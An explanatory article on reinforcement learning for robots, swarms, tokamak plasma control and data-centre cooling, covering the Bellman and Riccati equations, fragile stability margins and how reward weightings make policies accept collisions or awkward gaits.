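# Reinforcement learning in multi-agent robotics, swarms and optimal control, and its safety risks

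## How reinforcement learning works and why robotics and control adopted it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Nobody shows it the correct action, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that people have labelled. The method became widely known through games, such as when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in 2015. Engineers now use it to control walking robots and part of a chemical plant, and they are testing it on warehouse fleets, drones and a fighter aircraft. Much of this work draws on optimal control, swarm intelligence and game theory, three older fields that each had problems their own methods handled badly.

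### The learning loop

A robot carrying bins across a warehouse floor reads its sensors several times a second. These readings, called the observation, give its position, the distance to nearby obstacles and the direction of its destination. The robot then chooses an action, such as a change of speed or heading. Its movement and that of other robots put the warehouse in a new state. The robot then receives a new observation and a reward, which might be +10 for a delivery, −0.1 for every step that passes, and a large negative number for a collision. This loop repeats until the robot delivers the bin or hits something.

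The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Real robots rarely observe the whole state. For example, a laser scanner cannot detect what is behind a rack. Engineers call such problems partially observable, and often compensate by giving the controller a history of recent observations.

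A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The learner's aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return from time t is the discounted sum of future rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. The value function V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] is the expected return from state s when the robot follows a particular policy.

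An example with invented numbers shows how much the best policy depends on these definitions. Suppose a robot gains 10 for a delivery and loses 0.1 per step, and γ is 0.99. A direct route of 30 steps has a return of about 4.8 and a detour of 50 steps about 2.1, so the direct route is better. Now suppose the direct route has a busy crossing halfway along it, with a 5 percent chance of a collision that ends the run. If the collision penalty is 100, the expected return of the direct route drops to about 0.2 and the detour is better. A collision only subtracts from the return, as a step does, so a small enough penalty makes the risk worth taking. With a penalty of 10, the direct route still has an expected return of about 4, and the best policy leads to a collision on about one trip in twenty.

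The robot starts without any of these figures and has to learn them by driving. This requires exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. In one simple scheme, the robot usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. For continuous controls such as wheel speed, engineers more often add random noise to the command. The robot may never discover the detour if it explores too little, but if it explores too much, it keeps colliding long after it has enough data to locate the danger.

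### Deep networks and policy gradients

In a small problem, a program can store the value of every state in a table. This fails for a robot with a camera or laser scanner, because two readings are almost never identical and the table would have no entry for the current one. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the raw observation and outputs action probabilities or a value estimate. Because the network tends to treat similar inputs alike, the robot can act in situations that don't exactly match any it has met before, though not necessarily well.

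Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights directly. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. For each action it took, the algorithm computes an advantage, roughly the return that followed minus the value the network had predicted. It then shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For example, if the policy gave waiting at a crossing a probability of 0.30, and the robot waited and did better than predicted, the update raises that probability.

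Batches are noisy, though, and a few lucky runs can drag a policy a long way in a bad direction. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, restrains the step. It takes the ratio ρ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is commonly 0.2. Once the probability of waiting has risen from 0.30 to 0.36, a further rise earns nothing from that batch. The robot then gathers fresh data with the updated policy. The clipping governs the pace of learning and has no bearing on where the robot drives: a policy can reach a dangerous habit in small steps as well as in large ones.

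*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed reinforcement learning that had been used on physical robots. It found that the most mature controllers for four-legged robots relied mainly on PPO and related methods, because these work even with imperfect settings.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions to produce even a usable policy, according to the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). On real hardware, those interactions take time, wear out parts and can be unsafe. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need about 28 hours of continuous operation for one million of them and almost four months for a hundred million. A simulator runs many copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and a simulated crash damages no hardware. The chip maker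 NVIDIA trained a walking policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in about four hours on a single graphics card. The company cites equipment damage as one reason not to practise stairs on the real robot. Tang and colleagues found that the more mature systems had often moved from simulator to robot without further training, which means that any errors the simulator introduced into the policy carry over to the robot.

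### What each field hoped to gain

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time so that a system with known or estimated dynamics incurs the lowest total cost. An engineer writes down an equation of motion, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), and a cost for each combination of state x and control u, then computes the controls that minimise the total. The classic tools for this are the Bellman and Riccati equations. The problem is nearly the same as the one above, except that control engineers minimise a cost where a learner maximises a reward. The other difference is that a reinforcement learner can do without the equation for f as long as it can sample what the system does. This appealed to engineers working on systems whose f was hard to write down, such as a foot on loose ground, a slipping wheel or a hand turning an object.

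Another attraction of reinforcement learning is that a learned policy can optimise the whole task at once, whereas conventional drone controllers plan a trajectory and then track it. In their survey, Tang and colleagues credit this whole-task optimisation for reinforcement learning's success in drone racing. They also report that when a drone only has to follow set waypoints, learned policies tend to stray further from the path than carefully designed optimisation-based controllers.

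Swarm intelligence is the collective behaviour of many simple agents that follow local rules without central control. Craig Reynolds's 1986 program Boids produced lifelike flocks from three such rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their heading, and stay close to their average position. For a job such as searching a damaged building, however, designers seldom know which local rules would produce the group behaviour they want, and it is hard to derive the rules from that behaviour. With reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward for the group's result, and the algorithm searches for suitable rules by adjusting the policy that each robot carries.

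Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Its best-known solution, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can feasibly be computed for small games, but not for anything like a football match or an air battle, where the opponent also adapts. Researchers hope to handle such games with self-play, in which a policy trains against current or past copies of itself. The opponent then improves as fast as the learner, and nobody has to write one by hand. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi this way. The Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players with separate rewards.

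### How far physical use has gone

Tang and colleagues graded each system from 0 (tested only in simulation) to 5 (deployed in a commercial product), with laboratory and field trials in between. The grades are estimates because they rely on researchers' reports of their own experiments, often a single trial. Progress toward deployment was very uneven in 2024 and still is.

Four-legged walking was the most mature area. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported using learned control in robots for work such as industrial inspection. Boston Dynamics describes the version in release 4.0 of Spot's software as a hybrid of reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which uses a model of the robot to keep replanning a short stretch of motion. Its engineers say they test each change in simulation and on hardware before release, and the company later credited the learning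 with better recovery from trips and slips. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) demonstrates a policy that controls the same robot end to end and runs at over 5.2 metres per second, more than triple the top speed of the default controller. Customers' robots do not move this way.

The best-documented case of routine operation is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had failed to balance the liquid level against the use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator of the plant. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In early 2022 the policy ran the valves by itself for 35 days. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a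 plant manager recalls nervous operators phoning during this trial to ask whether they could switch it off. The plant formally adopted the policy after almost a year of field testing, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. The policy has now run for more than four years, and the column uses about 40 percent less steam than under manual control, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, and a comparison with manual control does not show that learning beats a better conventional controller. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stayed in force throughout, so the plant never relied on the policy for safety.

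The use of reinforcement learning in factory robots is harder to judge. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) gives a total that includes robots under every kind of control, and factories already picked and placed known parts well without reinforcement learning. Some order-fulfilment centres were reportedly using learned grasping by 2024, but learned assembly had not spread through industry. In January 2026, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) still described tests of learning on real robots as mostly confined to tabletop tasks.

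The Chinese company AgiBot is the most likely exception. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes a pilot, begun in 2025 at the device maker Longcheer, in which robots learn on the production line. In April 2026, the company announced that its robots were loading tablets into test stations on a mass-production line with a success rate above 99 percent, and named reinforcement learning as one of several components (AGIBOT, 2026). But Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) still called a six-day run on a Longcheer tablet line that June "prototype validation". The same article puts AgiBot's output at 15,000 humanoid robots, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use learned control.

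Reinforcement learning has produced striking results in flight, but these remain tests. A learned policy had matched human champions at drone racing before the 2024 survey, but most quadrotor work took place in indoor spaces without obstacles. In May and June 2025, a Gripen E fighter flew over the Baltic under the control of Centaur, an agent that the German defence company Helsing (2025) had trained by self-play. Centaur manoeuvred against a second Gripen flown by a human and signalled when to fire to the pilot on board, who stood ready to take back control. Defense News (2025) reported three flights. Helsing says the agent has human-level ability, but its announcement does not include the number of engagements won or lost.

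Fusion research is at a similar stage. *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (Google DeepMind, 2022) reported that a learned policy had controlled the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber ringed with magnets. Google DeepMind (2025) has since announced a partnership to apply AI to SPARC, a new tokamak. Most machine-learning tools for tokamaks are still stand-alone demonstrations, according to the Princeton work covered in *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026).

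As of 2024, reinforcement learning had achieved the least in self-driving cars and robot teams. In one of the few road tests in the survey, researchers ran a cruise-control policy on 100 cars to smooth traffic and limited its commands with hand-set thresholds. Most work on robot teams involved ground robots that share one reward and avoid hitting each other.

*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning only to decide the order in which warehouse robots plan their routes. A conventional planner then finds each robot a path that avoids those already planned. In simulation, this raised throughput by an average of 25 percent over the same planner with a random order. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* applies the 25 percent figure to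 "traditional algorithms" in general, which is broader than the paper's claim, and adds that the system is "still far away from real-world deployment". Zheng and colleagues also note that learning has not displaced the strongest search-based planners.

### From a game to a machine

A program can lose a game of Go without doing any harm, but careless exploration on a real robot can cause collisions, falls and irreversible damage. The harm can also spread beyond that robot. In an automated warehouse, one collision may force the operator to shut the whole floor for hours while staff resolve it, according to MIT News.

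Failures on real robots are also hard to study. In a simulator, an engineer can restore the exact state before a crash and rerun it with a corrected policy as often as needed. On the warehouse floor, the engineer can only approximate the battery charge, the dust on the sensor and the positions of forty other robots. Even routine training requires someone to return the robot to its starting position. Tang and colleagues found that most areas still lacked mechanisms for automatic resets and safe exploration, which left human supervision as the only alternative.

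People near a robot may step aside, hesitate or test what it will do, and a simulator can only approximate these reactions. Tang and colleagues found far fewer successes where robots work closely with humans, because realistic simulation and real practice are both expensive there. Other robots also make training harder if they are learning too, because the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) shift as their policies change. For example, a robot may learn to cross an aisle while other robots give way, but those robots may later stop giving way.

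## Learning an optimal controller and the fragility of the result

Reinforcement learning and optimal control are both based on an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. An engineer with a model of the machine can sometimes solve it by calculation, while a reinforcement learner approximates the solution from experience. Both can produce the same controller, and with either method, a controller that is optimal for one machine may be unstable on another that is slightly different.

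### The Bellman equation and the linear-quadratic problem

Suppose a system moves from state x to state f(x, u) under control u, and each step costs ℓ(x, u). Write J(x) for the lowest total cost that any sequence of controls can achieve from x. Bellman's equation breaks this total into the next step and everything after it:

J(x) = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + J(f(x, u)) ]

With rewards, discounting and a random next state, this becomes V\*(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γV\*(s′) ], where V\* is the value function of the best policy. Anyone who knows J or V\* can choose well by looking one step ahead, because the function accounts for what comes after.

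For most systems J has no formula. The main exception is the linear-quadratic problem, in which the dynamics are linear, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, and the cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target, and R sets the price of control effort. In this case J(x) = xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

and the best control is u = −Kx, with the gain K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The result is called the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

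A system with a single number for its state shows how this works. Let x be the distance from a target and x′ its value one step later, with

x′ = 1.2x + bu

Left alone, the error grows by 20 percent per step. The number b is the strength of the actuator, and the engineer believes that b = 1. Let the cost of a step be x² + ru², with r = 1. Substituting J(x) = Px² into Bellman's equation gives

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² ]

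Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2P/(1 + P) · x. Substituting this back gives P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P). A program can solve this equation by starting at P = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which produces 1, 1.72, 1.91, 1.95. The limit is about 1.95 and the optimal gain is about 0.79. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41, so the error shrinks quickly.

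### Learning the same gain from data

All of this relied on knowing the numbers 1.2 and 1. Control engineers already had adaptive methods for systems whose numbers they did not know. In an indirect method, the controller estimates a model from its data and solves the control problem for that model, re-solving it as the estimate changes. A direct method adjusts the controller without building a model. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) placed reinforcement learning among the direct methods. They argued that it matters most for nonlinear systems, where solving the control problem again at every step takes a lot of computation.

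Their main example was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. The learner estimates Q(x, u), the total reward for taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it nudges the estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + β [ r + γ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

where r is now the reward received and β is a small step size. No model of the system appears in the formula.

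In the scalar problem, with costs in place of rewards and no discounting, Q(x, u) is about 3.81x² + 4.69xu + 2.95u². Given only that Q is quadratic, a learner has to fit three coefficients. The u that minimises Q is then −4.69/(2 × 2.95) times x, or about −0.79x. This matches the Riccati gain, and the learner has found it without estimating 1.2 or b.

The learner does have to explore. If it always applied u = −0.79x, it would only ever see the error shrink to 41 percent at each step. A system with b = 2 and a natural growth factor of 1.99 would produce the same observations, so the learner could not tell the two systems apart, even though they need different gains. Adding some variation to u makes them distinguishable. Adaptive control has a similar requirement, called persistence of excitation. *Synchronous Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for Cognitive Autonomy* (Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis,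 2020) compares it to exploration.

Watkins proved that Q-learning converges to the right values in a finite problem if the learner stores them in a table and keeps trying every action. Sutton and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew how far such guarantees extended to neural networks and other approximations, which modern controllers depend on.

Current practice also differs from the 1991 picture when engineers freeze a policy after training it in a simulator. Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis describe reinforcement learning as a bridge between optimal control, which engineers compute in advance from a full model, and adaptive control, which keeps adjusting during operation. They warn that solutions computed in advance are vulnerable when the system's parameters drift. A frozen policy still reacts to what it measures but no longer learns, so it is exposed to drift in much the same way.

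### When cheaper control narrows the margin

In the scalar example, the learner gathered its data on a machine with b = 1. Suppose the controller then runs on a machine with a stronger actuator, and so a larger b. Each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − bK, so the loop is stable only while this factor lies between −1 and 1. With K at 0.79, the loop becomes unstable once b exceeds about 2.77.

If the designer decides that control effort hardly matters and reduces r from 1 to 0.01, the Riccati equation gives a gain of about 1.19. On the intended machine, this controller removes about 99 percent of the error in a single step, but the upper limit on b falls to about 1.85. At b = 2 the factor is 1.2 − 2 × 1.19, or about −1.18. Each correction then overshoots the target and leaves a larger error on the other side, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 5 centimetres in ten steps. The design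 with r = 1 has a factor of −0.39 at b = 2, so its error shrinks towards zero.

Neither design is fragile in every direction. The aggressive one tolerates a weaker actuator and is stable down to b = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the other. Both would also remain stable within any ordinary manufacturing tolerance. However, the cost function does not account for behaviour at b = 2. Each controller is already exactly optimal for its own cost at b = 1, so more thorough optimisation would not reveal the difference.

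### Doyle's result and its return in reinforcement learning

Engineers describe this kind of tolerance with stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the loop can change before it becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate, measured in degrees. In continuous time, an LQR that measures its whole state exactly is guaranteed to tolerate an actuator at half strength or any greater strength, and a lag of up to 60 degrees, whatever the system. A controller that acts at intervals, as in the scalar example, loses this guarantee but approaches it as the intervals shrink.

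Real sensors are noisy and do not measure everything, so engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the measurements with a model's prediction. The controller then applies the LQR gain to the estimate. This combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, and it is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that, unlike LQR, it has no guaranteed stability margins.

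Doyle proved this with one counterexample, a system with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let q be the price of deviating from the target, σ the intensity of the random disturbance, and m the true strength of the actuator relative to the model. The controller's gain grows with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). One condition for stability is that

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

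If q and σ are both 1,000, the product d·f is about 1,135, and the loop becomes unstable once the actuator is about 0.09 percent stronger than the model assumes. Increasing q or σ can bring this limit on m arbitrarily close to 1. The loop is this fragile partly because the filter predicts the effect of every command as if m were exactly 1. Even a small error in m therefore makes the estimate wrong, and large gains feed that error back into the next command.

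In Doyle's example, lowering the penalty on control effort or assuming stronger disturbances reduces the margin, although some engineers of the time had been making these changes because they believed it made their designs less sensitive. Doyle added that systems that are stable on their own can have the same problem, and that designers would have to test the margins of each LQG controller. The result helped to motivate robust control, a branch of the field in which engineers design a controller for a whole set of possible systems.

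Forty years later, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simple reinforcement learning method to Doyle's problem. Their policy had four adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the system. They trained it from 30,000 random initial settings, with 100 gradient steps for each. The best policy performed about 8 percent worse than the optimum on the LQG objective. It was stable only while the actuator's strength stayed between 0.963 and 1.011 times its nominal value, and its phase margin was a third of a degree. Its slight suboptimality made it slightly more robust than the exact LQG solution, which was stable only between 0.980 and 1.0007 times the nominal value.

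Venkataraman and Seiler computed the gradients exactly from the model, whereas a real learner would estimate them from noisy trials. The fragility they found therefore comes from the objective rather than bad luck in the data. Their result doesn't show how common the problem is, because Doyle built the example to be as bad as possible, and a learned policy for another machine may have wide margins. But most robots also act on partial and noisy measurements, so a high reward is not evidence of a wide margin.

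In the same paper, Venkataraman and Seiler tested a remedy by multiplying the actuator's input by a random factor during training, at first within 10 percent of 1 and eventually within 40 percent. Increasing the range widened the margins but worsened the controller's performance on its objective. Adding more random disturbance from outside narrowed the margins. Such a disturbance, like a gust of wind, pushes the system without changing how it responds to commands. To handle a stronger motor, which does change the response, the policy has to be trained with that change.

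### Tokamak plasma control

Tokamaks are a demanding test of learned control because the plasma is unstable, the coils all affect one another, and no sensor measures the plasma's shape directly. Physicists often want a vertically stretched plasma because it holds heat better, but stretching makes it prone to drift up or down until it hits the wall. Engineers conventionally calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback loops for position, current and shape. The loops usually use PID controllers, which respond to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Engineers have to do new design work for each new plasma shape.

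In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL replaced these loops with one neural network on TCV, EPFL's research tokamak in Lausanne. The network took 92 magnetic and current measurements and the desired shape as input, and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it entirely in a simulator, typically for one to three days with 5,000 copies running in parallel. The reward combined the errors in shape, position and current, with extra weight on the worst of them.

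In the main demonstration, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres for the plasma boundary. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres acceptable. Other policies produced plasmas in unusual shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. When the reward depended only on keeping the plasma's position and current steady, the learner found a rounder plasma that lacks the vertical instability, a sound solution that nobody had specified.

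The team took several precautions. A conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the learned policy at a preset time. During training, the simulator varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments, a technique called domain randomisation. It also ended an episode with a large penalty if the policy exceeded limits on quantities such as coil current, or entered conditions that the simulator was known to model poorly. These penalties shape what the policy learns, but they cannot block a bad command from the trained network.

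*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same machine, reports the same problem as in the scalar example. The team made the reward stricter about small errors in shape, and the error in simulation fell from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres. On TCV, however, the policy trained with the stricter reward had an error of 0.86 centimetres, against 0.70 for the policy trained without it. The team suspected that the plasma's resistivity that day was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy performed worse there. Each policy was compared on only one discharge, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. In another test, a policy brought two features of the magnetic field to the intended distance apart, but the plasma then began to oscillate vertically and the policy lost control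 of it 0.58 seconds after the handover.

By October 2026, researchers had demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning on five tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D in San Diego, and EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, 2026). In the tests on DIII-D and HL-3, researchers kept the learned part of the controller within narrow bounds. On HL-3, a policy controlled the plasma for 400 milliseconds in the middle of a discharge, with 30-millisecond transitions at either end, and PID controllers ran the rest (*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, 2024).

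On DIII-D, the learned controller took over late in a discharge, partly to avoid disturbing other groups' experiments, and the conventional fast loop for vertical position could keep running alongside it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025) reports that switching this loop off partway through one discharge made no visible difference. But heating power in that discharge was higher than in the reference case used for training, and the policy kept the plasma's centre in place while the outer edge moved considerably closer to the wall. After the team changed how the simulator treated temperature and pressure, the retrained controllers kept the overall shape error within about 1.5 centimetres.

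*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with classical methods. It compares a learned policy with an LQR and with the PID controller of EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. In simulation, the policy tracked the target about as well as PID with less control effort from the coil. It then ran in more than ten real discharges. In seven that the team selected as representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to PID, and the control effort was again lower. The team added an integral term, a standard part of PID control, outside the neural network to correct for differences between the model and the machine.

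In one campaign of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 38 percent ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and vertical displacement accounted for 77 percent of the identified causes. A better controller could therefore help, but a few stable discharges are not enough to show whether the learned policy would lower the disruption rate.

For ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, the evidence still comes from simulations. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy to hold an ITER-sized plasma at a chosen stored energy and safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field lines twist. The policy brought both within 5 percent of target in 85 of 100 cases. They then tested the policy, without retraining it, on two plasma models with different heat transport and heating. The overall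 error rose from about 3 percent to about 5.3 percent on one model and 4.3 percent on the other. This is encouraging, but the three models cover only some of the possible plasmas, and the error could be larger on others.

Choi and colleagues also report that the policy responded appropriately to a false sensor reading. When the energy measurement was 50 megajoules too high, the policy lowered the heating until the reading returned to the target of 270. By subtraction, the true energy was about 223 megajoules. Any feedback controller that relies on its sensor would do the same, so this test shows that the policy uses feedback, which does not protect it against a faulty sensor.

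A neural network can also control a plasma without learning by trial and error. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with a network derived from the physics of the control problem, but lists routine operation as future work.

### Data-centre cooling

Cooling a data centre is a much slower control problem. Pumps, chillers and fans must keep the servers below a temperature limit while using as little electricity as possible, and the best combination depends on the weather and the computing load. Google has published the best-known results, but not all of them came from reinforcement learning. In 2016, the company announced that DeepMind's neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Those networks predicted the effect of different settings from historical data, which is closer to what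 Sutton and colleagues call an indirect method.

In 2018, Google let a successor system control the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against operators' limits before carrying it out. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time, and the system was designed to discard actions when its predictions were too uncertain. Google reported an average saving of about 30 percent.

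Tracey and colleagues mention data-centre cooling among the real-world uses of reinforcement learning, citing a 2022 paper by Jerry Luo and others at Google and DeepMind. In that paper, live trials at two commercial facilities, run in partnership with the building-equipment company Trane, saved about 9 and 13 percent of energy. These savings are considerably smaller than the famous 40 percent figure, but they are better evidence for reinforcement learning.

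### The missing certificate and three replies

Control engineers object that a learned controller has no stability certificate, meaning a proof that the system will return to its target from every state in a stated region. For an LQR, this proof takes a few lines of algebra. The TCV policy had about 266,000 parameters and controlled a nonlinear plasma, and Degrave and colleagues left its robustness analysis for later work. Successful discharges are evidence about the conditions in which they took place, and a controller that works perfectly at b = 1.8 can diverge at b = 1.9.

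The objection is sound, but conventional control guarantees less than it may seem to. A certificate applies only to the model, and engineers design tokamak controllers on linearised approximations of the plasma. The disruptions on EXL-50U happened under conventional control. Classical methods do give engineers a margin, a number for how wrong the model may be before the proof fails. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) offers a partial substitute, an experiment that estimates from data how much delay or extra gain a control loop can tolerate when no model exists.

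One response is to train for robustness, as Venkataraman and Seiler did. In the scalar example with cheap control, suppose that half the training runs have b = 1 and the other half b = 2. A gain of 1.19 now has an infinite average cost, because half its runs diverge. The best compromise is a gain of about 0.75, which remains stable until b reaches about 2.9. If b turns out to be 1, this controller's cost is about 24 percent higher than the specialised one's. The training gives robustness only to the kind of variation that the designer thought to include, so it would not help against, say, a delay in the sensor.

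Another reply is to supply the missing proof with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If such a function exists, the system must settle at the target. For the gain of 0.75, x² works. Each step multiplies x by 1.2 − 0.75b, which lies between −0.3 and 0.45 for every b from 1 to 2, so x² falls by at least 79 percent. This proves that the system settles for every b in that range, whereas test runs can check only some of the values.

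For a neural policy, researchers can train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function and then search for states in which it fails to decrease. The learned value function is a natural starting point, since the optimal cost Px² in the linear-quadratic problem is itself a Lyapunov function. But the search has to cover the whole region, which becomes harder with every added state variable, and it needs a model of the dynamics, which the learner was meant to do without. In 2002, Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto avoided part of this difficulty by letting the learner choose only among controllers designed so that any sequence of choices would be safe. This restriction leaves the learner less freedom to improve on what engineers already know.

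The most common safeguard in practice is to keep a conventional controller ready to take over. This requires no proof about the neural network, but the switch must happen while the conventional controller can still recover. In a data centre, temperatures change over minutes, so a person has time to notice a problem and act. The most stretched plasma in the 2022 experiments had an instability growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement nearly triples in 0.7 milliseconds, which is seven steps of the controller. Any fallback there must be automatic and detect the failure within those few steps.

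## Writing a reward for a physical task and how robots exploit it

An optimal controller works well only if its cost function captures what the designer wants. In the linear-quadratic problem, that function has two terms, one penalising error and the other penalising control effort. The reward for a walking robot often has ten or twenty terms, and the designer has to choose and weight each one.

### A weighted sum

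The reward is usually a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which each term measures one aspect of the behaviour and each weight sets its importance. *PROOF* (2026) lists the terms for training a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. The largest gives 1.5 · exp(−e²/0.25) points for walking at the commanded speed, where e is the speed error in metres per second. Other terms penalise bouncing and jerky joints, and subtract 1 point for each body part, other than the feet, that touches something. The weight on joint acceleration is only 0.00000025, but the term squares the acceleration, so a joint accelerating at 1,000 radians per second squared subtracts 0.25 points. Many rewards also penalise motor effort, to save energy.

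The weights determine how much of one aim is worth giving up for another. With a commanded speed of 1 metre per second and the smaller terms left out, a dog that stands still earns about 0.03 points per step, and one that walks at that speed while dragging a knee earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the dog cannot reach the speed any other way, dragging the knee is optimal.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, point out that engineers have no systematic procedure for choosing the weights on a reward's terms. One response is to use fewer terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that rewards for humanoids often had more than 20, and argues for adding a term only when it proves necessary. But a missing term can matter on hardware. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), removing either the term for foot height or the one for stumbling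 made the humanoid take faster steps with dangerous spikes in impact force.

### The price of a collision

Suppose a delivery robot can learn either of two policies. The fast one gains 2 extra points per trip and collides on 5 percent of trips. The cautious one gains nothing extra and collides on 0.1 percent. If the reward subtracts C points for each collision, the fast policy averages 2 − 0.05C per trip and the cautious one −0.001C. The fast policy is therefore optimal when 0.049C is less than 2, that is, when C is below about 41.

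The learner finds the optimal policy for either penalty. With a penalty of 40, a robot that follows that policy and makes 1,000 trips a day has about 50 collisions a day. With a penalty of 42, the cautious policy is optimal and the robot has about one.

The threshold also depends on what the robot can do. If better training cuts the fast policy's collision rate to 1 percent, the threshold rises to about 222 points. A penalty of 100 then no longer rules out the fast policy, so the optimal robot has 10 collisions a day instead of one. This is the right choice if a collision only scratches a bumper and 100 points covers the repair, but not if the robot might hit a person and the designer picked 100 because it looked large.

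In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this kind of calculation for rewards from published research on self-driving cars. They compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher score. They also worked out how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. For all nine rewards, that crash rate was at least 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. These figures are not predictions of crash rates, because a policy trained on a lenient reward may still drive safely where doing so does not lower its reward.

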